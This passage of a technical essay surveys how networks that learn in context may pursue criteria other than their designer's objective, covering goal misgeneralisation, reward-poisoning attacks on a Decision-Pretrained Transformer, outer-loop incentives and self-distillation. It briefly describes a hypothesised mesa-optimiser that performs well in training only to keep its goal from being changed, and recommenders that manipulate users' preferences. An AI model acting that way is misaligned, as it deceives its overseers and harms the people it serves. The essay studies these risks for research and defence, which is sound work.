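- The inner criterion is the C of the two-tier formula, a short rule that predicts how the network responds to new histories.

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) allows the reward to be either a function inside the agent or a number that arrives with each observation. In the networks considered here, the reward arrives with the observations, so anyone who can write to the context can change it without modifying the weights.

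### A training loss that contains no reward

In algorithm distillation, the recorded rewards are only inputs. The loss measures how closely the network imitates the source algorithm and does not favour high rewards over low ones. The network learns to get higher rewards only because the source algorithm did.

Suppose the engineers changed the source algorithm to minimise reward and recorded it as it learned. The recorded rewards would fall from episode to episode. A network that learned to imitate these records, with exactly the same loss, would get less and less reward on a new task, because the direction of improvement comes from the data.

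The designer's objective enters each of the main training methods at a different place:

| Method | What the training score measures | Where the designer's objective enters |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Total reward over a trial | The reward function |
| Algorithm distillation | Match with recorded actions | The choice of source algorithm |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Prediction of the best action | The labels |

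In RL², the training score is usually a sum of the same rewards that the network receives as input, so the two are easy to confuse. But engineers could train the network on one number and give it a different one as input.

### Giving a limited agent a different reward

Designers sometimes have good reason to give an agent a reward that differs from their own objective. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes a designer with some purpose from the agent that learns, as Singh, Lewis and Barto did in 2009. The designer supplies the signal from which the agent learns, and may observe things that the agent can't.

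Sorg, Singh and Lewis defined the optimal reward problem in 2010. As *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) summarises it, an agent with limited reasoning does worse at its task if it tries to optimise the reward it observes, so the designer looks for another reward that enables it to learn the task. In the notation of the designer's problem, the aim is to find

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\sum_{M}p(M)\,U(A_r,M)$$

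where A_r is the agent when it works with reward r, and U is the designer's score for what that agent does in task M. If the agent could plan perfectly, the designer could do no better than to give it U itself. With a limited agent, a different reward can compensate for the limitation.

The slot machine provides a small example. Take an agent that remembers everything but doesn't plan ahead, so it always chooses the arm with the higher expected reward on the next pull. It always pulls left, because 0.5 is more than the 0.4 it expects from an untried right arm. Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for the first pull of the right arm. That pull is now worth 0.6, so the agent tries it and from then on behaves like the exploring player. The designer cares only about coins:

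| Agent | Reward it works with | Average coins in ten pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Coins | 5.0 |
| Short-sighted | Coins, plus 0.2 for the first pull of the right arm | 6.7 |
| Short-sighted | Coins, plus 0.6 for every pull of the right arm | 4.0 |
| Plans all ten pulls | Coins | 6.7 |

With the small bonus, the short-sighted agent earns as much as the perfect planner. The large bonus makes it stay at a dead arm, because 0.6 is more than the left arm's 0.5. A modified reward therefore has to suit the agent's weakness. An RL² network doesn't need this bonus to explore, because its training score already includes all the later pulls.

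Other work on reward design also separates the reward an agent receives from the standard the designer uses to judge the agent. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), a designer changes the reward to steer an agent towards a permitted set of policies, but tries to keep the new reward close to the original and judges the resulting policy by the original reward.

A designer may also change the reward as the agent learns. In a worked case in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the learner starts by choosing actions at random. The designer gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and every other action the highest. Once the learner has dropped the worst action, the designer also penalises the second worst, and so on. The first reward doesn't distinguish the best action from the second worst, so nobody could work out the designer's preferences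 from it.

### Objectives that agree only during training

The inner criterion can also differ from the designer's objective by accident. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. Programmers specify the base objective, which is the criterion by which training selects the network, but not the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its own search.

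Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes. All the doors in training are red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to a door, or it might skilfully navigate to a red object. After training, its actions depend on its weights and inputs, and no longer on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, in which a mesa-optimiser understands how training works and scores well only to keep its own objective from being changed. They call their analysis of how training would lead to this outcome speculative.

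"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the work on RL² and on Wang and colleagues' similar networks as closer to mesa-optimisation than any other research at the time. But learning from context does not make a network an optimiser in the paper's sense. The exploring player at the slot machine adapts without searching through anything, and the experiments on forward passes did not show a network comparing plans.

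But a mismatch doesn't require an internal search. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) summarises several experiments in which agents kept their skills in new conditions but pursued the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers placed it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but ran to the right-hand end without the coin. In another experiment, agents learned to collect keys and open chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents collected every key, although half were useless.

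One can object that these cases don't apply to a network that reads its reward. The maze agent's weights contain a preference for red, whereas an in-context learner's weights need not specify a goal. In Dark Room, the network goes wherever the reward is, and if the engineers move the reward, it searches again. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input, their network performed at chance, so it had been using that input. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar possibility, an optimiser whose objective "points to" information about the base objective in its input. They suggest that this could require a shorter description than a complete internal copy.

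The objection correctly distinguishes reading a reward from having a fixed goal, but the problem then becomes how the network uses the reward, which training also determines. In Dark Room, where every reward is 1 or 0, a network could learn to stay where the reward is high, or to stay where it is anything other than zero. Both rules produce the same behaviour in every training task. If the engineers later put a reward of −1 on one square, a network that had learned the second rule would stay there.

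Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to this. An agent in a three-dimensional world had learned to follow a red expert bot, which visited a series of spheres in the correct order. When the experimenters introduced a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and ignored indications of negative reward. Although information about reward was available, the agent acted on a different cue that had predicted success in training.

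### False rewards in the context

The rewards a network reads in its context normally match the true rewards, so good performance can't show which of the two the network pursues. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) separated them by letting an attacker falsify some of the rewards that a Decision-Pretrained Transformer reads, and scoring the network on the true ones.

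Their main test used bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. Each arm's average reward lay between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. On 40 per cent of pulls, the attacker added a fixed positive or negative amount, different for each arm, to the reported reward. It learned by trial and error to choose amounts that reduced the network's true reward, and was penalised if the changes became too large.

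Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.8 and arm B gives 0.3. If the attacker subtracts 1.5 from A's reward on 40 per cent of pulls, A's reported average falls to 0.2, and a learner that relies on the averages will choose B. However, A's reported rewards form two clusters, around 0.8 and around −0.7. A learner with the right training could infer that the lower cluster is false, since no arm in this family has a negative average.

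To provide such training, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the network and its attackers together on 200 tasks, with a separate attacker for each task. The network saw the falsified rewards, but its labels were still the truly best arms. The table shows how much true reward each learner lost over 500 pulls, compared with always choosing the best arm. By our calculation, choosing at random would lose about 167.

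| Learner | No attack | Attack aimed at this learner | Random false amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| The same, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| UCB that ignores extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Training against attackers greatly reduced the losses, and the test attackers came from separate training runs, so the network had not memorised them. The network acted on an estimate of the true rewards even where the reported averages favoured another arm. Neither version had any reward in its training loss. Their training differed in how the rewards in the context related to the labels.

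The network's resistance was fairly specific to the kind of attack it was trained on. Against random false amounts, it did no better than the ordinary network. Sasnauskas and colleagues also built an adaptive attacker, a transformer that bases its changes on what the learner has done so far. Against this attacker, a network trained only on fixed attacks lost 88.1, not much less than the ordinary network's 97.9. A network trained against adaptive attackers lost 37.1, but it lost 21.3 without any attack, compared with about 12 for the ordinary network.

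Sasnauskas and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small version of Dark Room with two goals, worth 1 and 2 per step. An attack aimed at the ordinary network cut its true reward from 307 to 144 per episode. The network trained against attackers earned 242 under the attack aimed at it, but only 267 without an attack. They suggest that this network approximates posterior sampling with a posterior corrected for the attacker's behaviour.

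We can't conclude that the ordinary network pursues the reported reward and the other pursues the true reward, because a learner that wanted the true reward and trusted every report would fail in the same way as the ordinary network. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. The ordinary network never saw a false report in training, so training gave it no reason to treat the two rewards differently.

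### How an outer loop changes the incentives

The training procedure can change what a learner pursues even if the reward or loss stays the same. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing their future inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

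One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The agent's learning algorithm counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Defection is the intended behaviour here because an agent that ignores the future has no incentive to change its future inputs.

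Without an outer loop, this learner almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, including their weights. The rewards and the inner learning algorithm stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often learned to cooperate.

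The outer loop ranked learners by their reward in the latest round, which depends on the previous move as well as the current one. A consistent cooperator scores 0 and a consistent defector −1/2, so the outer loop copied the cooperator. It did so even when it intervened after every round, which made its time horizon no longer than the inner learner's. A different outer loop, which adjusted the weights to increase the total reward across the rounds it covered, produced cooperation only when it covered more than one round.

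Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so a different learner benefits from its cooperation. If a share c of the population cooperates, a cooperator now scores −(1 − c) on average and a defector scores c − 1/2. The defector is half a point ahead whatever the value of c, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most settings.

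It did not work in a simulated news service, where the articles shown affected both what users liked and whether they stayed. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues saw this extra change only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on a weak learner could miss it.

Such failures can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. An agent that rarely changes its move usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, so cooperation appears to bring higher immediate rewards.

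These inner learners changed their weights as they learned, so the experiments don't directly test networks that learn in context. But RL² creates a similar incentive because it trains the network to maximize the sum of rewards over a trial of several episodes. This objective makes early exploration worthwhile, but if the environment includes a person whose preferences persist from one episode to the next, it also rewards the network for changing those preferences early. Scoring each episode separately would remove that incentive, but also the incentive to explore for the sake of later episodes.

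### The same payoffs with a different attitude to risk

A network trained on average reward is indifferent to risk, as long as the average stays the same. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, produced networks with other attitudes without changing what any outcome pays. They changed how often the outcomes occurred in training, according to the network's own estimates V̂ of their value:

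$$\rho(o\mid a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta\hat V(o)}$$

T is the true probability of outcome o after action a, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If β is negative, outcomes that the network values become less likely, as if an opponent were working against it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the network then values an action at its average outcome plus β times the variance.

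In their experiments, a green marble gives a reward of 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. Suppose one urn contains seven green and three red marbles, and another contains ten white ones. The average reward from the mixed urn is 0.4. With β = −1, and with value estimates equal to the rewards, the probability of drawing green from it in training falls from 0.7 to 0.24, and the average reward falls to −0.52. The network therefore learns to choose the white urn. After training, the draws follow the true probabilities again, but the network remains risk-averse.

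Grau-Moya and colleagues trained recurrent networks in this way, five for each setting, and tested them on every possible mixture of the three colours. In one version the networks saw the contents of both urns, and in another they had to learn them from 20 draws. With β = −1 the networks usually chose the safe urn, and they took more risks as β increased. At β = 0 they were close to neutral. The choices that a network with β = −1 made between these urns fit both a cautious learner with correct beliefs and a neutral learner that expects bad luck.

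Another experiment concerned ambiguity, where the probabilities or payoffs are unknown. The researchers trained 20 networks on red, green and white marbles. The networks' estimates were similar for familiar urns but differed for urns with marbles of a new colour. Another network then learned to choose an urn using the average and spread of these estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the first 20 networks had not been trained on. The blue marbles paid 1 in one condition and −1 in the other.

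The test used yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks. The final network tended to choose urns with yellow marbles if blue had been good and to avoid them if blue had been bad. The payoffs for red, green and white were the same in both conditions. The network's response to an unfamiliar object therefore depended on whether earlier unfamiliar objects had been good or bad, which its performance on familiar urns could not show.

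### What performance in training can rule out

Good performance in training excludes an inner criterion only if following that criterion would have lowered performance there. If following a rival criterion would lead to a loss of at least Δ on a share q of the training tasks, a network that followed it would have an average regret of at least qΔ, so a lower measured regret rules it out. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the door of a maze, and one maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red object elsewhere. An agent that always went for red objects would lose at least 0.01 on average. If every door in training is red, q is zero, and even a perfect score doesn't show whether the agent seeks doors or red objects.

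A random test can also miss the rare cases that separate the two criteria. If one maze in a thousand separates them, a random test of 1,000 mazes has a 37 per cent chance of including none. It would be more efficient to choose tasks on which the plausible criteria disagree. Hubinger and colleagues mention a related proposal by Amin and Singh to infer a reward function from behaviour by choosing environments adaptively.

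Two networks with equal average scores may still behave differently, because they can lose points on different tasks. Identical behaviour on every training history would be stronger evidence, but it would not rule out any criterion that leads to the same actions. An agent that has passed the test with blue doors may be seeking doors, or it may be seeking anything red or blue set into a wall, and only a door of a third colour would distinguish the two.

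Experimenters can narrow the possibilities further by intervening during use. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose well under many local changes to their environment. If experimenters know what such an agent is trying to achieve, they can reconstruct its implied model of the relevant causes from the points where its choices switch. For example, an agent choosing between two medical treatments will switch from one to the other as the experimenters change how common each form of the disease is. The switching point depends on how effective it takes each treatment to be.

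The theorem starts from a known goal, however. To infer an unknown goal, experimenters have to make assumptions about what the network represents as true. For a network trained on a specified set of tasks, they can base these assumptions on the task distribution, as in the comparison with Bayesian learners. They can then falsify a reward, reverse its sign or move it, and compare the network's response with the response that would be best under each candidate criterion.

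## Language models, whose training tasks nobody specified

Experimenters can base their assumptions on a task distribution only if somebody has specified one, and nobody has done this for language models. Engineers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The text contains many small tasks, such as continuing a list of translations, but nobody listed them or set their probabilities. Later stages change the weights again. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem many times, and a program rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes this as the dominant method for reasoning models.

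Users, software tools and web pages supply the finished model's context, and the engineers control none of them.

The link between optimal training and Bayesian updating still holds for the first stage, because some ideal predictor of the training text exists, but nobody can work out what it would predict. Suppose a prompt lists ten coin tosses, seven of them heads. The uniform prior gave a probability of 8/12 that the next toss would be heads. The ideal predictor of text would instead predict how people who write such lists continue them, and some of those people made up their tosses. So a model that departs from 8/12 may still be predicting text correctly.

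Several premises of an outer guarantee are therefore missing:

| Premise | What it provides | Situation for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known task probabilities | Bounds for a single task or a different mix of tasks | Nobody can calculate the probabilities or the density ratio C |
| A single training score | An optimum that theory can describe | Each stage has its own score, and a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one |
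| Contexts that arise in their usual proportions | A limit on how often bad histories occur | A user or a web page can supply a rare context on purpose |

Engineers can still test a model on a sample of real requests to estimate its average performance on similar ones. To predict its behaviour in other contexts, they would have to know how it learns from those contexts.

### Testing for Bayesian updating

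Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose a learner predicts the next toss, makes up a toss according to that prediction, adds it to the record and predicts again. The made-up toss contains no information about the coin, so on average the prediction should stay the same. Formally, for every k,

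$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

where Z₁ to Z_n are the observations so far and the learner itself generates everything between n and n + k. This is the martingale property. The predictor with a uniform prior has it. After seven heads in ten tosses it predicts heads with probability 2/3. A made-up head would raise this to 9/13 and a made-up tail would lower it to 8/13, and the average is (2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 2/3.

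Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients, in which a company uses a language model to fill in the other 50. If the model lacks the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last, even though the order is irrelevant.

They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on coin tosses, on numbers from a bell curve and on short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 tosses and generated either 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether statistics of the generated tosses fell within the range for a Bayesian reference model. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common with 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly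 failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient descriptions, also failed there.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence for this, because small faults accumulate. If a model has a one per cent chance of going off track at each toss, it will do so in 22 per cent of sequences of 25 tosses and 63 per cent of sequences of 100. The researchers avoided very long sequences and removed outliers for this reason. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model, which was not instruction-tuned.

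Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from small open models. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had been instruction-tuned. The others usually gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent regardless of the bias given in the prompt. Showing the models actual tosses in the context had more effect. Three tosses improved the predictions markedly, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

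To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads fell from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian learner that gradually discounts old tosses. After each toss, this learner multiplies its counts for heads and tails by γ and then adds one to the count for the latest result. If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If γ is less than 1, the total weight of past tosses stays below 1/(1 − γ), however many there are.

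| Model | Best-fitting γ, before → after instruction tuning | Largest total weight, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 → 0.31 | 2.0 → 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 → 0.47 | 8.4 → 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 → 0.91 | 3.2 → 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors, not faulty updating. But a learner that discounts earlier tosses so heavily that its whole record counts as only two tosses is far from Bayesian about a coin that stays the same. Discounting did suit this experiment, in which the coin changed. Instruction tuning also changed the discount factor γ greatly, and not always in the same direction, so a measurement made after one training stage may not hold after the next.

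A learner that discounts the past would pass the martingale test. Suppose γ is 0.5, the total weight has settled at 2, and the current prediction for heads is 2/3. A made-up head raises the prediction to 5/6 and a made-up tail lowers it to 1/3, which again averages 2/3. The martingale property is therefore necessary for Bayesian learning about a fixed coin but not sufficient. Another check by Falck and colleagues could detect the discounting, because it measures whether a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more tosses. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

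Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale idea to multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question many times in a row, keeping its earlier answers in its context. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities of the answers drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. If the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced the drift.

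A stable prediction can still be wrong. On a set of common-sense questions, the model chose correctly 78 per cent of the time when it answered once, but 50 per cent of the time when it generated long sequences of answers without the five starting answers. Including the starting answers brought the figure back to 78 per cent. They had mixed effects on how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on one set of exam questions, but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on the common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues stress that levelling off doesn't prove that the model has become a martingale, or that its probabilities are well calibrated.

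These tests support the view that language models shift their predictions in the direction of the evidence, but weight it in ways that depend on the model, the prompt and the latest training stage. They rule out treating a language model as an exact Bayesian learner with an unknown prior. The 2025 and 2026 tests needed exact probabilities, so they cover small open models and not the largest commercial ones.

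### Testing for exploration

A model that predicts coins well may still explore badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits described entirely in the prompt. In the harder version, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The models had no special training for the task.

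The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs. A prompt could present the arms as buttons or advertisements, and could include a hint about the need to explore. It could list every past pull or summarise the number of pulls and average reward for each arm. The model could reason in writing before it answered, or answer at once, and it could name one arm or give probabilities for all of them.

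Rewards alone would not have shown which designs worked, because with such similar arms luck hides the differences in runs of 100 pulls. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted "suffix failures", runs in which the model never chose the best arm again after a certain point. A greedy player, who tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the highest average, can fail this way. If the best arm gives no reward on its first pull and any other arm gives one, the best arm's average is zero and the other's stays above zero, so the player never returns to the best arm. The probability of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35 per cent.

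GPT-4 with the most basic prompt did worse than that, with suffix failures in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs of 500 pulls each. Some other combinations failed by choosing all the arms about equally often and never settling on the good one. The only combination that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised history and written reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 pulls each, it had very few suffix failures and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The same prompt failed when a full list of pulls replaced the summary.

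The researchers' software, not GPT-4, produced the summary that made the difference. The counts and averages in it are a sufficient statistic for this bandit, so the software was doing part of the inner learner's work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that in harder problems, with many arms or situations, nobody may know what to put in such a summary. These results are for models released in 2023, with the prompts the researchers tried, and they don't establish a limit on what later models can do.

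Harder problems may require specialised training. One option is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to maximise the total reward over several attempts, as in RL², and keeps the text of earlier attempts in its context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores each response separately. Suppose a coding agent has three attempts at repairing similar faults. Guessing works half the time, so three guesses produce 1.5 repairs on average. If the agent instead uses its first attempt to run a diagnostic test, it repairs nothing on that attempt but has a 90 per cent chance of success on each of the other two, for an average of 1.8 repairs. If training scores each attempt separately, the test receives no reward and the agent learns to guess.

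Such training also restores one missing premise, since engineers must choose the practice tasks and can test the model on new tasks from the same source. A guarantee obtained this way would cover only tasks from that source. The model's responses to all other contexts would still depend on the earlier stages and on how the new training changed those responses.

### One network for every computable function

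Could the architecture itself provide a guarantee, whatever the training text contained? Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a theorem that rules this out in general. There is a single transformer Γ, of finite size and with fixed weights, such that for every computable function φ some finite prompt π_φ satisfies

$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi\cdot\text{tokenize}(x))\big)=\varphi(x)$$

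for every input x on which φ is defined. Here "generate" means that the network writes tokens one at a time, each added to its context, until it writes a stop token. The two other functions only translate the input into tokens and extract the answer. Neither has enough computing time to calculate φ in general.

The proof constructs the network. Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two unlimited tapes of zeros and ones and a short list of permitted instructions: move one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell contains a particular digit, or halt. A prompt contains a program for this machine. For example, leaving aside how the proof encodes inputs, these five instructions add one to a number written as a row of ones:

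1. If the current cell is 0, jump to instruction 4.
2. Move right.
3. If the current cell is 1, jump to instruction 2.
4. Write 1.
5. Halt.

The network carries out the program by writing down each step, and it uses attention to recover the machine's state from what it has written. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary multi-tape Turing machine needs on the order of t log t written steps. The network has to write them down because, as earlier work had shown, a transformer that answers immediately can't even determine, for inputs of every length, whether the number of ones is odd.

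In Russell and Subramanian's terms, Γ is an architecture M and the prompt is the program. Whoever writes the prompt is then the designer, and the people who set the weights have only built an interpreter. For any computable pattern of behaviour, some prompt makes Γ produce it, so a guarantee against that behaviour must refer to particular weights, restrict the permitted contexts, or both. Inspecting the prompt cannot always show what Γ will do. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, so none can decide whether Γ will finish responding to an arbitrary prompt.

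The theorem does not show that trained language models behave like Γ. Qiu and colleagues chose Γ's weights by hand. They also assumed exact arithmetic, unlimited room for written steps, and a form of attention that uses only the best-matching tokens. A real model has a limited context window and limited precision, and training may never produce such weights. The UCB algorithm is computable, so some prompt makes Γ follow it, but in the bandit experiments GPT-4 failed to explore with nearly all the prompts researchers tried.

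### Training on the model's own response to context

In all these cases, what the model learns from a context is lost when the context ends. Self-distillation makes it permanent by training the model to behave without the context as it already behaves with it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees a request x together with an expert's demonstration c, and the student sees only the request. The student writes a response y, and training changes its weights to reduce

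$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises responses that the student gives more often than the teacher would. The method needs no reward function. It relies instead on what Shenfeld and colleagues call the In-Context Assumption:

$$\pi^{*}_{k+1}(y\mid x)\approx\pi(y\mid x,c)$$

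The left side is the best next policy, where "best" means earning a high reward without moving far from the current policy π_k. They assume that seeing a demonstration changes the model approximately as a good training step would. If so, the demonstration implies a reward for each response, log π(y | x, c) − log π_k(y | x). A response whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the model sees the demonstration gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4, and one whose probability halves gets about −0.7.

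Shenfeld and colleagues checked the assumption on a task in which a model with seven billion weights must choose the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42 per cent of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations, when it acted as the teacher. Each demonstration answered the same request, so copying could explain much of this, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's written explanations and found valid reasoning in each. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a network trained to imitate the demonstrations directly. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while direct imitation lost them.

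With this method, the inner learner helps design the next network. Its continuation policy after a demonstration becomes the target for the new weights, somewhat as Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent writes its own successor. Engineers still choose the demonstrations, the loss and when to stop. But any fault in how the model reads its context becomes part of the target, and the tests on coins and bandits showed several such faults.

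Agrawal and colleagues proved that a small, idealised training step on the reverse divergence can lower the student's reward even when the teacher's reward is higher. In their example, the three possible responses are excellent, mediocre and bad. In the table, we use our own numbers for this example and take one step of size 0.1. The last row uses their proposed alternative loss.

| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
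|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
| Student before the step | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.400 |
| After a reverse-divergence step | 14.1% | 47.9% | 37.9% | 0.381 |
| After a forward cross-entropy step | 14.7% | 53.7% | 31.6% | 0.416 |

The student gives the mediocre response far more often than the teacher does, so the reverse divergence mainly pushes that response down. Much of the lost probability goes to the bad response, and the student's average response gets worse. If the teacher stayed fixed and training continued until the student matched it, the student would still end up better than it began. But in self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student.

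Agrawal and colleagues found a second problem with existing methods, which correct each token separately and ignore its effect on what comes later. In a two-step example they constructed, this leads to an average reward of 1/3, while the full gradient leads to 2/5.

Their method, DistIL, minimises the forward cross-entropy, the average of −log π_θ(y) over the teacher's choices, in situations that the student reaches. It also passes credit back to earlier tokens. They prove that, under what they call "standard local assumptions", moving towards a better teacher raises the student's expected reward. For a single choice, their formula implies that a small step of size η raises the average reward by about η times the teacher's advantage. If misleading added context makes the teacher worse than the student, the advantage is negative and the same step lowers the reward.

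In tests on biology, chemistry, materials science and physics with an eight-billion-weight model, DistIL generally scored higher than a method based on the reverse divergence. On biology, the other method's score fell markedly after about 100 training steps. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that a forward divergence worked best in practice, although their theory pointed to the reverse one.

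### When the original context comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that showing a model instructions it has already absorbed often harms its performance, although we might expect it to make no difference for the worse. They distilled system prompts, game hints and advice on solving mathematical problems into several models, then tested each model with and without the original context. Restoring the context lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, and often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

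The table shows four of the combinations. Each pair gives the success rate without the context, then with it. "Harm" is the share of successes without the context that become failures with it.

| Model and task | Before distillation | After distillation | Harm | After distillation with anchoring | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 60.0 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 65.3 | 15.7% | 74.7 / 75.3 | 1.6% |
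| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 5.5 / 43.0 | 51.8 / 40.6 | 22.1% | 51.3 / 50.5 | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 65.6 / 75.8 | 63.8 / 52.6 | 41.2% | 69.5 / 65.4 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, FrozenLake | 0.0 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 86.5 | 5.6% | 74.5 / 70.1 | 13.3% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which scores the student only when the context is absent. As training changes the shared weights, the student's behaviour with the context can therefore change in any direction. The exploring player's response to pulling left first was similarly unconstrained because its training never included that history. Here the omitted history is likely to occur, since a user may well paste in the instructions that the engineers distilled.

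Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, penalizes differences between the student's responses with and without the context. If the average divergence between the two is D nats, restoring the context changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(D/2) on average over the test questions. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an average change of at most 0.1. The penalty reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 percentage points on average across all of them.

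In the last row of the table, anchoring made the result worse. The smaller model still benefited from the hints after distillation, and anchoring it to its behaviour without hints removed that benefit. Engineers would need to know how much of the context a model has absorbed before deciding how strongly to anchor it. The size of these effects is uncertain, because Wang, Chen and colleagues trained each model only once and tested each game on 128 boards.
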